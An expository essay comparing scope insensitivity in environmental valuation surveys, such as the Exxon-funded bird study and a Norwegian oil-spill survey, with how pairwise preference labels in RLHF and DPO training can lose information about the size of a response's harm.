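# Scope insensitivity in valuation surveys and magnitude blindness in comparisons of AI responses

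## Valuation surveys, pairwise ratings and where magnitude can be lost

Carson (1997) describes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* a survey in which shoppers offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that when people compare an AI system's responses, a response with a spelling slip can lose in the same way as one with dangerous medical advice.

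Economists call the bird result scope insensitivity, meaning that the stated value of a good changes little or not at all when its quantity changes. They have argued about it since the 1980s because governments use such surveys to put a money value on clean water, wilderness and wildlife, sometimes in lawsuits. The AI case matters because developers use comparisons of this kind to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. If the comparisons contain no information about how much harm a response would do, training may treat a misspelt word and a dangerous dose as equally serious errors. The resemblance between the two cases suggests a connection but could be superficial, and testing it requires tools from both fields.

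### Pricing goods that nobody sells

Contingent valuation is a survey method for valuing goods that have no market price. It asks people the most they would pay for a specified change, such as the protection of a stretch of forest. The amount they state is their willingness to pay (WTP).

Economists can value many unpriced goods without asking people what they would pay. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes how they can estimate the value of fishing at a site from travel costs and the number of trips people make, and the value of a neighbourhood's amenities from house prices. These methods need behaviour that shows up in some market, so they miss the value of a wilderness to someone who would pay to keep it intact but never goes there. Economists call this passive use value, non-use value or existence value, and it can be most of a good's total value. Chung (2025), in *Can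 virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites an estimate that it makes up 62 percent of the Amazon rainforest's value.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, a team that included Carson estimated for the state that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Other economists put the direct loss from missed recreation at $4 million. Carson, who worked on the government's side of the case and defends the method, argues that when passive use matters, the alternative to asking people is to assign a value of zero to something the public evidently cares about.

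Such surveys vary widely in quality. According to Carson, a careful one describes a problem, a government plan to deal with it, and a tax or utility bill through which everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs. In many surveys, researchers ask respondents whether they would support the plan at a stated cost, rather than asking them to name an amount, and randomly assign different costs to different people. Support should fall as the cost rises, and researchers can use the rate at which it falls to derive a dollar figure from the yes-or-no answers.

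Without a market price for comparison, economists check whether survey answers are consistent with each other. In a scope test, researchers describe a smaller and a larger amount of the same good and see whether people would pay more for the larger. The US Department of Commerce convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow after the Exxon Valdez dispute, and in 1993 the panel recommended that surveys meant for litigation should pass a scope test. The test sets no standard for how much more people should pay. Economists now study that using scope elasticity, the percentage change in WTP for a one percent change in quantity. Studies often fail even this test. Chung cites a review in which 27 of 59 studies of non-use values did not pass.

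### Different people, the same person, and packages

An external scope test shows different quantities to different people, while an internal test shows several quantities to the same person. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, ran an external test that asked each of four groups about a different size of oil spill in Arctic Norway. In their baseline analysis, willingness to pay differed by more than chance would explain only between the smallest and largest spills. People would pay 1,086 kroner to avoid the small spill and 1,869 to avoid the very large one. Chung's participants each saw two programmes in random order, one protecting 20 percent of the Amazon and the other 50 percent, which allows an internal test.

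Whether each respondent sees one quantity or both can determine the result. Respondents who see both can tell that the survey is about quantity and can keep their two answers consistent, while those who see only one have nothing to compare it with. Carson recounts in his 1997 paper that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who first raised the problem of scope in the 1980s, argued that researchers had missed it because their experiments showed the same subjects different quantities.

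Scope insensitivity also gets mixed up with the embedding effect. People show an embedding effect when they value a good differently on its own than as part of a larger package, and often about as highly as the whole package. A short telephone survey that Kahneman and Jack Knetsch published in 1992 makes the difference visible. They took three goods, each meant to contain the next: environmental services, disaster preparedness, and rescue equipment and personnel. Three groups of 66 to 78 people started at different points in the list, priced the good they started with, and then said how much of that sum they would allot to the narrower ones. Carson reprints the mean amounts:

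| Good | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

People who were asked only about rescue equipment valued it at $122.64, while those who were first asked about two broader goods valued it at $14.12. This difference, shown in the bottom row, is called embedding. The external scope test compares the amounts each group gave for the first good it was asked about, which were $135.91, $151.60 and $122.64 for three goods of very different breadth. Each column is an internal comparison, where the amounts drop steeply as the good narrows, as they almost have to when people are dividing up a total.

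Carson gives an ordinary economic explanation for the bottom row. A person who has already paid for a broad package has less money left, and the rest of the package may partly substitute for the part in question. He also doubts that the survey was a fair test of scope, because Group I had little reason to think that "environmental services" covered the disaster preparedness that the interviewers described at length to Group II. Even if that doubt is misplaced, the terms should be kept separate, because economic theory predicts a good deal of embedding but does not predict that people who want more of something will pay nothing extra to get it, unless they already have all they want.

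### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers of language models also have to value something that has no price. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful, tactful and safe answer, so developers train on collected judgments instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this method, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow a user's instructions. Second, they gather pairwise comparisons, which are judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model that can score any response. Third, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

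In many public datasets, another language model picks the winner instead of a human judge. RLHF is also now only one of several training stages. Developers also train models on worked examples and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so comparisons matter most for qualities that no program can check.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. No judge ever supplies that number. Training has only the winners and losers to go on, so it needs an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. For responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

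$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, for which the formula gives about 0.88, so a judge should pick A roughly 88 times in 100. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Training starts from the choices judges actually made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible, which raises the score of each chosen response relative to the one it beat.

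Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model. Each response's change in log-probability from the reference model, multiplied by a scaling factor, replaces its score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

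A pairwise choice is ordinal data because it records only which option is better. Cardinal data also record how much better it is. An amount of money is cardinal, at least if $10 expresses twice the strength of feeling that $5 does. Yes-or-no answers in valuation surveys can still yield dollar estimates because each respondent weighs the good against a known cost, and the costs vary from person to person. A judge who prefers one chatbot response to another has compared it only with the other one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method restricted to such comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

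### Where the size of a harm can drop out

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Consequence size is how much harm or benefit a response would cause. Preference strength is how much better a rater thinks one response is than the other. The chance of being chosen is how often a response would win if many judges, or one judge repeatedly, compared the same pair.

Whitfill and Slocum's two examples show the difference between the chance of being chosen, preference strength and consequence size. Nearly every judge would prefer text without an obvious spelling error, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice, so the chance of being chosen is close to 100 percent in both cases. Preference strength presumably differs a lot between them, and consequence size differs by far more. If the bad medical response is wrong only in the dose and reads as smoothly as the good one, the consequence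 size stays the same, but a judge who does not know the right dose has no reason to prefer either response, and the choices may split evenly.

A reward model can reflect the size of consequences only if raters take it into account in their judgments, the labels record it, and the fitted scores preserve it. The information can be lost at any of these steps.

**The rater does not register it.** Raters show magnitude blindness when their choices or their stated preference strength do not change with consequence size. They may lack the knowledge to see the harm, or they may see it and give its size no weight. This is the counterpart of scope insensitivity, and it is where the bird survey belongs. The shoppers answered in dollars, a scale with room for any difference they cared to express, so whatever flattened their answers had done so before they wrote anything down. (It could have been the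 way the questionnaire described the birds, which is a large part of the dispute among economists.)

A pairwise label records which response is better, but not by how much. A judge can be appalled by the medical advice and only faintly irritated by the misspelling, and still press the same button both times, however expert or careful they are. Magnitude blindness in AI comparisons can therefore arise even with alert raters, so evidence of scope insensitivity in surveys does not by itself explain it. A graded label or a stated price would let the appalled judge record the difference, but it would not help a judge who had not noticed the danger.

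**The fitted model does not recover magnitude.** Labels can record magnitude that never reaches the reward model's scores. Lambert reports that some early RLHF projects had judges mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they favoured one response, then reduced the marks to a binary signal to train the reward model. With binary labels, magnitude can only be inferred from how often judges agree. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses, and a single choice can't show how often judges would agree. A reward model pools what it learns across similar pairs, so it may still give a fair estimate of the chance that a response is chosen. Inferring preference strength from that estimate requires assuming that judges agree more often when they care more. This assumption fits the spelling slip poorly, because nearly all judges agree on which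 response is better but hardly any care about the difference.

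## The case that stated payments express attitudes, not values

Critics of contingent valuation think the shoppers' answers barely changed with the number of birds because the shoppers had no price for birds in mind, and the sums they named expressed how they felt about birds dying in oil.

The critics start from the economic idea of a preference, by which a person who wants something should want more of it, at least until they have enough, and should pay more to get it. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) lists the assumptions needed to read a stated payment as a preference of this kind: respondents have well-defined preferences, they choose consistently, neither the accident nor the questionnaire has shaped what they want, and they would pay the stated amount in a real choice. If careful tests keep showing that people offer no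 more for a larger quantity, at least one of these assumptions is false.

### The bird study

Exxon hired Desvousges's team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina after the Exxon Valdez spill. One of them had read in a newspaper that more birds died in waste-oil ponds along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than in the spill. The ponds were a simple subject, less likely to upset people than a tanker accident. The team chose 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds because the number killed in real oil spills had spanned that range.

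In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. The 1,205 participants were adults who were not full-time students. Each filled in a paper questionnaire that took 10 to 12 minutes and mentioned only one of the three numbers. The team picked Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, so few respondents would ever watch or hunt these birds and the answers would mostly reflect passive use value.

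The questionnaire described the flyway and the ponds, and then a proposed federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. After a reminder to consider income, expenses and other uses for the money, it asked for the most the household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" to prevent that number of deaths. (In pretests, "willing to pay" had confused people.)

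The team kept 855 of the 1,205 answers. They dropped 206 that gave no figure and 95 zeros from people who had objected to some part of the exercise, for example because they thought the oil companies should pay. They also dropped 18 answers that exceeded a quarter of the respondent's income or came to $10,000 or more, and 31 outliers that a statistical check had flagged for their pull on the results. The appendices report what happens under other rules:

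| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed questionnaires | 398 | 408 | 399 |
| Answers in the main analysis | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean payment | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median payment | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Mean with the 31 outliers put back | $162 | $127 | $134 |
| Mean after cutting a tenth of answers from each end | $47 | $63 | $62 |

Two tests that compare whole distributions without assuming a particular shape found no significant difference between any two groups in the main analysis. The p-values ranged from 0.145 to 0.457, and the team treated 0.10 as the threshold for weak evidence. They then estimated means of $59, $59 and $71 with a model that accounted for respondents' age, hunting experience, reading about waterfowl and concern about bird deaths. A logarithmic version of the model gave $81, $80 and $123, and in that version the 200,000-bird group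 differed significantly, but only at the 10 percent level. The team trusted the first version more because it fitted better.

They also calculated that the $12 gap in that version would have become significant with samples at least twice as large, so the study cannot show that the number of birds had no effect. But the effect it leaves room for is small. Going by the estimated means, a hundredfold increase in birds raised payments by about a fifth in one version of the model and about half in the other. (How much they should have risen is a separate question, and a harder one.)

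The treatment of outliers moved the means far more than the number of birds did. It was also inconsistent: an answer of $1,550 was kept in the 2,000-bird group while 14 answers of $1,000 were cut from the 20,000-bird group, presumably because the check compared each answer with others in its own group. The evidence for sensitivity to quantity is strongest when both ends are trimmed, with the one-sided test between 2,000 and 20,000 birds close to significance (p = 0.06). Even then, payments do not rise between 20,000 and 200,000 birds. The medians, which a few huge answers can't distort, stay within $2 of each other under every outlier rule.

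### Small spills and all spills

The team's second experiment has received much less attention. Another 1,607 shoppers at the same malls read about a plan for oil-spill response centres. In one version, local centres at ports would prevent 90 percent of the environmental damage from spills of under 50,000 gallons but could do little about larger ones. The other version kept the local centres and added regional ones, which would prevent 75 percent of the damage from larger spills. The bigger programme therefore included everything in the smaller one.

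Half of the shoppers named their own figure. On average, they offered $144 a year for the small-spill programme and $95 for the one that covered all spills. The median was $50 for both. The difference between the means was statistically significant, even though the programme that covered all spills should be worth at least as much.

The other half said yes or no to a single amount between $10 and $1,000. Under the team's preferred model, these answers implied a mean of $240 for small spills and $354 for all spills. Economic theory predicts a higher figure for all spills, but the estimates were so imprecise that the team would have needed about three times as many respondents to establish a difference of that size. A third of the shoppers asked about $1,000 agreed to pay it every year, while only 3 percent of those who named their own figure went that high. Desvousges and colleagues suspected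 that people with no clear value in mind had taken the offered amount as a hint about what was reasonable.

This experiment is easier to fault than the bird study. The questionnaire described equipment and staff at some length but did not say how much wildlife or coastline the centres would save, an objection the authors accept. The team also removed the word "small" because pretest participants disliked it, as it seemed to imply that such spills were unimportant. Without it, a shopper who did not know how oil spills are measured may have thought 50,000 gallons was a very large spill.

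### Exxon's role

Exxon paid for both experiments when it expected the government to claim damages based on such a survey. The authors describe their independence slightly differently. In 1992 they wrote that their sponsor "imposed very few constraints" and never suggested that they reconsider their findings. Kevin Boyle, one of the team, says in a foreword to the 2010 edition that they chose their lines of research "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". Desvousges recalls in his preface to the same edition that Exxon sent its economists a list of ideas it wanted researched, and that the bird study began as a response to it. In a paragraph about Exxon's commitment to the project, he also thanks three people for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research".

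These accounts are not entirely consistent. Still, Desvousges says he had expected the survey to pass the test, and the authors say they started out believing that careful work could measure such values. A sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask more easily than what strangers in a mall write down, and the tables are detailed enough to show how each decision about the data affected the results.

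The oil industry funded much of the critical research. The 1992 preface lists Jerry Hausman and David Schkade, both mentioned again below, among the other researchers working for Exxon.

### Objections to the bird study

Defenders of contingent valuation have objected to how the team collected its answers. At one mall recruiters led people to a side room, and at the other people sat on benches with clipboards. No interviewer went through the questions with them, unlike in a full-scale survey such as the one for Alaska. Nearly half of the respondents were in their twenties and about 60 percent were men. An unrepresentative sample would make an estimate of what the whole country would pay unreliable, but it does little harm to a comparison between groups drawn at random from the same shoppers. Inattention is a more serious worry, because people who skim a questionnaire may not take in a number.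 But the number appeared in the payment question itself, and the team knew of no experiment in which intensive interviews had solved the problem.

A stronger objection is that the survey's wording hid most of the hundredfold difference in deaths. Along with the number of deaths, each group read what share it made up of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl. This was "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000, and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. The team gave both figures because people in earlier focus groups had tended to work out percentages themselves. But someone in any of the three groups who remembered only the percentage would have known that a small part of the population was dying.

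Desvousges and colleagues reply that if people's preferences really are flat over this range, contingent valuation is of little use for the many accidents that affect only a small share of a species. This is a good point about lawsuits, but it doesn't explain the shoppers' answers. The flat answers are hard to interpret as a coherent preference about population shares, because people would have to place nearly all of the value on saving the first 0.02 percent of the birds and almost none on saving the next 2 percent. More plausibly, the percentages made three very different numbers look alike, in which case the answers are probably better evidence of how people read a questionnaire than of how they value birds.

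The monograph itself suggests a further problem, which may be the most damaging. In pretests, respondents often tried to estimate what the policy would cost instead of what it was worth to them, and the team added a sentence in bold type to discourage this. But the nets, ponds and regulation were the same in all three versions, so anyone who still answered with a fair share of the cost would have had no reason to offer more for more birds. After nine months with the data, the team concluded that "different people solved the valuation problem differently", and that only some of the respondents' methods corresponded to what economists want to measure. If so, respondents could have had preferences about birds but answered a different question.

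In his 2010 foreword, Boyle argues that a test in which each person sees a single quantity demands more of respondents than a market does, because shoppers can compare alternatives.

### Lakes, rescue crews and wilderness

The bird study would be less convincing if it were the only evidence. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea back to a telephone survey that Kahneman reported in 1986. Ontario residents said how much tax they would pay to maintain fishing quality in the lakes of the Muskoka region, the Haliburton region or the whole province. They offered almost as much for one region as for all of Ontario. Boyle calls this evidence weak and presents the bird study as a more rigorous attempt to answer the same question.

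In the survey of rescue services described earlier, from *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) gave all three groups the same introduction to a broad range of public services, including education, police and roads. They found no significant difference between the groups' first answers and concluded that the breadth of the good had no discernible effect. Because the groups were small and such answers usually vary widely, their test could have detected only a large effect. Still, the broadest good did not attract the highest payment, which counts against the view that the answers measure value.

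Peter Diamond, Hausman and two co-authors applied the test to wilderness areas in *Does Contingent Valuation Measure Preferences?* (1993). As Heberlein and colleagues describe the design, separate groups said what they would pay to protect one of three areas in the western United States from commercial logging at a rate of 1 percent of the timber a year. The Selway-Bitterroot wilderness covers 1.3 million acres, the Bob Marshall 1.0 million and the Washakie 0.7 million. Stated payments did not differ significantly, and several other comparisons of wilderness areas also failed to show sensitivity to size. The researchers concluded that whatever such surveys measure, "they are not measuring consumers' economic preferences over environmental amenities".

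Diamond and his co-authors surveyed a representative sample by telephone, so the objections to surveys conducted in shopping malls do not apply to their results. But the largest area in this comparison is less than twice the size of the smallest, which makes it a much weaker test than a hundredfold difference in the number of dead birds. People may also care about a wilderness for reasons that have little to do with its acreage.

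### What the dollars might express instead

Desvousges and colleagues say their study did not determine why people failed to respond to quantity. To show that stated payments express attitudes, the critics need to explain how people arrive at a figure, and they have proposed several explanations.

Kahneman and Knetsch think that people are buying moral satisfaction, and that the amount they state is what the good feeling of contributing is worth to them. They report that separate ratings of how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes predicted the causes' ranking by payment. On this account, quantity matters only if a larger programme makes people feel better about contributing. Helping to save 2,000 birds may feel about as worthy as helping to save 200,000, so the two payments should be close. The account also fits the steep drop in payments for rescue equipment among people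 who had already stated a payment for a broader package, since they had already bought most of the satisfaction.

A person might sincerely pay $80 for moral satisfaction and feel it was well spent. But the $80 would be for the feeling of having contributed, so a court that used it to set damages would be charging an oil company for that feeling instead of for the harm to the birds. This account fits donations better than the bird question, which asked about higher prices under a federal rule that would apply to everyone. However, some pretest participants explained their answers by referring to what they usually gave to charity.

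Kahneman and his co-workers later suggested that people also judge by prototype. Since nobody can picture 200,000 birds, people imagine a typical scene, perhaps one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the emotion it evokes determines the payment. The scene is the same whatever the number, so this account predicts that quantity will have no effect unless something draws attention to it. It also predicts that details unrelated to the number, such as whether the imagined bird is a swan or a gull, could matter a great deal. The account explains the bird results more easily than the gap between small and all spills. If people pictured the same scene for both programmes, their payments should have been similar, but the larger programme attracted less money.

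In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) give the broadest account. They argue that people who answer in dollars, whether in these surveys or as jurors setting punitive damages, are expressing an attitude on an unusual scale. An attitude here is a feeling for or against something, which can be weak or strong. People can tell roughly what a 7 means on a scale from 0 to 10 because the scale has a top. A dollar scale has no top, so each person has to decide what counts as a large sum. Two equally outraged jurors might therefore write down very different amounts.

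Suppose people rated the importance of saving the birds from 0 to 10. A rating of 6 for 2,000 birds and 7 for 200,000 would be unsurprising, because a rating is not expected to grow in proportion to the number of birds. If dollar answers express the same attitude as ratings, payments should rise a little with quantity, in line with how much more strongly people favour the larger programme. This prediction fits the modest rise from $59 to $71 better than the prototype account does.

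Attitudes can also favour the smaller good. Heberlein and colleagues point out that a person may like a part more than the whole, or know more about it, and should then offer more for the part. They ask respondents in northern Wisconsin about goods where this could easily happen, such as one well-known chain of lakes and all the lakes in two counties. Something similar might explain the oil-spill result, if shoppers liked trained local firefighters and wildlife volunteers more than a national system, but the experiment did not test this.

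Most of the direct evidence for the attitude account compares stated payments with other ways of giving an opinion. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues, 1993) reports that average stated payments across 16 public issues correlated highly with ratings of importance. A grant from the oil company Chevron supported the work. *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman and Ritov, 1994) describes research in which people read one-sentence descriptions of threats to the environment or public health, each with a one-sentence remedy. Some people said how much they would contribute. Others rated their opinion of the remedy, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction of contributing. All of these measures put the issues in nearly the same order.

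The bird data show a similar pattern. In the team's preferred models, shoppers who agreed that any waterfowl death is a serious problem offered $39 to $62 more than the rest, depending on the version they saw. A hundredfold increase in birds added only $12 to the average. Household income ought to affect what people can afford, but it had no detectable relation to payments in the same family of models, although it had one in the comparable models of the oil-spill answers.

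These correlations alone do not favour attitudes over values. On either view, people who think a problem is important should be willing to pay more to solve it, so any sensible measure of value would correlate with ratings of importance. The views differ on whether a dollar answer contains information that a rating leaves out, most obviously about quantity. Kahneman and Ritov also report that people's ranking of issues sometimes depended on how the researchers asked, and that people sometimes offered less for something that should have been worth more. Those findings are harder to reconcile with settled preferences, and the attitude account depends more on them and on the scope failures than on the high correlations.

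### Diamond and Hausman's conclusion

Desvousges and colleagues accepted that oil spills might cause losses to people who never visit the coast, but thought the available estimates too unreliable for setting damages in lawsuits. Diamond and Hausman went further in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994). They argued that contingent valuation surveys do not measure the preferences they are meant to measure, and that changes in survey technique were unlikely to fix this. Respondents might instead be expressing an attitude, enjoying the thought of giving, or roughly guessing what would be good for the country. Diamond and Hausman concluded that some number was no better than none, because none of these responses would give a court or an agency the figure it needed.

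Hausman was harsher in 2012, in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, where he described three problems that two decades of research had failed to solve. People overstate what they would pay. They demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Their answers also respond too little to scope and depend on how researchers package the goods. He thought this third problem was the hardest to solve. In his view, respondents often have no stable preference and invent an answer on the spot.

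If Hausman is right, people would still invent their answers to a better questionnaire. The experiments of the early 1990s support him by showing that ordinary, well-pretested surveys could fail to detect enormous differences in quantity. But they cannot show that every survey would fail, and the bird study's percentages and its pretest participants' guesses about cost are specific reasons to think that another questionnaire might have done better.

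## The case that insensitivity comes from survey design and diminishing value

Defenders of contingent valuation accept that people sometimes offer the same sum for very different quantities, but deny that this is inevitable. Carson argues that well-designed surveys usually avoid it. When it does happen, he and other defenders look for ordinary explanations, such as that respondents may already have most of what they want or may have understood the question differently from the researcher.

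### Surveys in which payments rise with quantity

Diamond and Hausman wrote in 1994 that the only quantitative scope tests they knew of were the critics' own. Carson searched the literature and listed 31 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and their payments differed significantly. Passive use value was thought to matter in 19 of them. He found only a handful of failures, which he attributed to small samples, poor survey design, doubts about whether the good would be delivered, and the use of telephone or shopping-mall surveys.

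Carson counted generously. He listed a study if it contained one difference with a p-value below 0.10, even if other comparisons in it failed. One listed study found that Kentuckians would pay less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75 percent of them. Carson also wrote or co-wrote six of the studies. But most of the researchers had split their samples for reasons unrelated to scope, so they had little incentive to publish only when a scope test succeeded.

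Heberlein and colleagues counted 22 studies in Carson's review, of which four failed outright and two gave mixed results. They found even this troubling, arguing that the theory of gravity would be in doubt if one rock in five landed on the ceiling. Nearly half of the studies failed in the later review that Chung cites. Carson's list refutes the claim that people cannot respond to quantity when they value things they will never use, but it does not show that failures are rare.

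Two of the studies are especially good evidence. Both interviewed people at home, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and the other about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in northern Australia. In each survey, two groups heard identical descriptions of the ecosystem, the plan and the method of payment, but the scope of the good differed. Carson reports that people in both surveys would pay almost twice as much for the larger good (p < 0.001).

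Carson also finds sensitivity in the critics' own data. Kahneman never published a statistical test of his claim about Ontario's lakes, and Carson estimates from the published graph that people offered 50 percent more for the whole province than for Muskoka. In the wilderness survey by Diamond and his co-authors, a separate group offered a mean of $78.90 to protect all 57 wilderness areas in the region, compared with $28.54 for the Selway-Bitterroot alone, which has about a tenth of the acreage. Payments rose with the area, though not nearly as fast.

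For goods that people use, such as fishing sites, economists can also compare survey answers with behaviour. Carson and three co-authors gathered 616 comparisons from 83 studies and found that the survey estimates averaged 89 percent of those based on behaviour. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.78, which would be surprising if survey respondents ignored the size of the good. But economists cannot make this comparison for passive use value.

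### Reasons to pay little more for much more

Economic theory does not say that the value of a good has to keep growing at the same rate as its quantity. Suppose that the most a household would pay to save $n$ birds is

$$V(n) = \$100 \times \frac{n}{n + 200}$$

This household would always pay a little more to save another bird, but would never pay more than $100 in total, however many birds it saved. It would pay $91 to save 2,000 birds, $99 to save 20,000 and $99.90 to save 200,000. A survey with a few hundred people in each group would almost certainly miss these differences.

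The ceiling in the example is a limit on substitution, because beyond a certain point no number of birds can make up for losing other things that money buys. Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, show that when preferences have such limits, sensitivity to scope can be arbitrarily small without violating the usual assumptions of consumer theory. They add that not every small response is acceptable, because if people would give up nearly all their other consumption for a large enough environmental gain, their payments would have to respond to scope.

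The same formula gives $50 for 200 birds and $9 for 20. If diminishing value explains a flat response, payments should rise steeply at some smaller quantity, and researchers can look for that rise. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant panda habitat in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. Without such evidence, diminishing value is only a possible explanation.

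Household budgets could also limit how much payments rise with the size of the good. The economists Alan Randall and John Hoehn pointed out that the money a household can redirect at short notice may be a small part of its income, because rent, loan payments and other commitments are hard to change quickly. Kahneman and Knetsch thought the sums in these surveys were too small for wealth to restrict them, but a family with $150 to spare this year can't offer ten times $80, even if it values the larger good that much.

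More of a good is sometimes worse. The economist Michael Hanemann designed a survey about three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, evidently because they had paid attention to its effects. The third rise would have toppled many of the tufa towers, the mineral columns for which the lake is famous, and displaced some species while helping others.

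### Answering a different question

Diminishing value and tight budgets can't explain why Kentuckians offered less for all the horse farms than for three-quarters of them. The researcher who ran that survey thought people found the complete plan implausible. Someone who doubts that a government can save every farm may place more value on a promise to save most of them. Carson makes a similar objection to the oil-spill experiment by Desvousges's team, in which the promised success rate was lower for large spills than for small ones. That objection is less convincing, because the larger programme also included everything in the smaller one.

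In a 1989 book, Carson and Robert Mitchell, who worked together on many of these surveys, listed doubts about delivery among several sources of error. Another is a vague description, which leaves people to fill in the details. Someone asked about the lakes of one region may assume that the government would clean up the others as well. People may also treat a small, specific harm as a symbol of a larger one, and answer a question about one oil spill as if it were about oil spills in general. In both cases, two groups asked to value different things may have had the same thing in mind.

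A survey can describe two goods clearly and still fail to make respondents see them as different. Carson gives the example of a habitat that supports five endangered species. Researchers tell one group that buying the land will protect all five, and another that it will protect only two. The second group may reason that protecting the land protects everything that lives there. If so, both groups would be right to offer the same amount.

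People may also give little thought to quantity if they think nobody will act on the survey. Carson argues that respondents answer carefully when they believe the results could influence a government decision and that they would have to pay if the plan went ahead. A yes-or-no question about a tax then gives them much the same incentive as a referendum.

In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe how they tried to prevent such errors in the Exxon Valdez survey. They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys of 720 people in total. In the final survey, interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interviews explaining the damage, the prevention programme and the payment. They asked what people had in mind when they voted and later let them change their votes. However, the survey had no external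 scope test, so it does not show whether such care makes people sensitive to quantity.

Better evidence comes from surveys that researchers changed and ran again. In a pilot study of information about toxic chemicals in sport fish, people offered no more for a complete programme than for a partial one. The researcher rewrote the questionnaire more clearly, and a difference appeared. Carson mentions a similar experience in a study of air pollution. These cases suggest that clearer explanations help, although a researcher who keeps revising a survey until it shows sensitivity to scope will eventually get that result by chance. The way a survey is conducted is not decisive either, since the economist John Whitehead and his colleagues found sensitivity to scope in a telephone survey.

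### Four oil spills in Arctic Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg tested many of these explanations on a single set of answers. In April 2013, 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel completed a survey about the famous Lofoten archipelago on the Arctic coast. They read that a ship accident was certain to cause an oil spill there within ten years unless the government took new safety measures. Each person considered one of four spill sizes. The small spill would soil 5 kilometres of coast and the very large one 400. A map and a table showed how many birds and seals would die, how much shoreline the oil would soil, and how long seafood would be unsafe to eat. Each person then voted on whether to pay an extra tax of between 100 and 2,500 kroner a year to prevent the spill.

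Lopes and Kipperberg used the votes to estimate mean payments of 1,086, 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 kroner, or about $116 to $200 at the exchange rate they give. Payments for the smallest and largest spills differed clearly (p = 0.002), but the average p-value over all six pairs was 0.14. The groups for the two middle sizes had only 200 people each, which made differences harder to detect.

They then adjusted the analysis for one possible explanation at a time:

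| Analysis | Small spill (NOK) | Very large spill (NOK) | p, smallest and largest | p, all pairs | Elasticity, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,086 | 1,869 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Equal perceived chance of each spill | 1,020 | 2,394 | <0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Diminishing value built into the model | 1,086 | 1,859 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Importance of preventing damage | 1,150 | 1,899 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
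| Belief that the survey has consequences | 1,433 | 2,457 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Past visit to the area | 1,450 | 2,260 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Experience of oil spills | 1,106 | 1,924 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Higher household income | 1,248 | 1,967 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Warm-glow motives | 689 | 1,485 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| No assumed distribution of payments | 1,141 | 1,327 | <0.01 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

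The adjustment for perceived chances is the most persuasive. Although the survey described every spill as certain, people on average gave the small one a 54 percent chance and the very large one only 27 percent. It makes sense to pay less to prevent something that probably won't happen. When Lopes and Kipperberg estimated what people would pay if they thought all four spills equally likely, preventing the very large spill was worth 2.3 times as much as preventing the small one, up from 1.7 times before the adjustment. Mitchell and Carson had described this kind of error decades earlier, so Lopes and Kipperberg did not invent the explanation to fit their data. However, people gave their probabilities after voting, and some may have chosen them to justify their votes.

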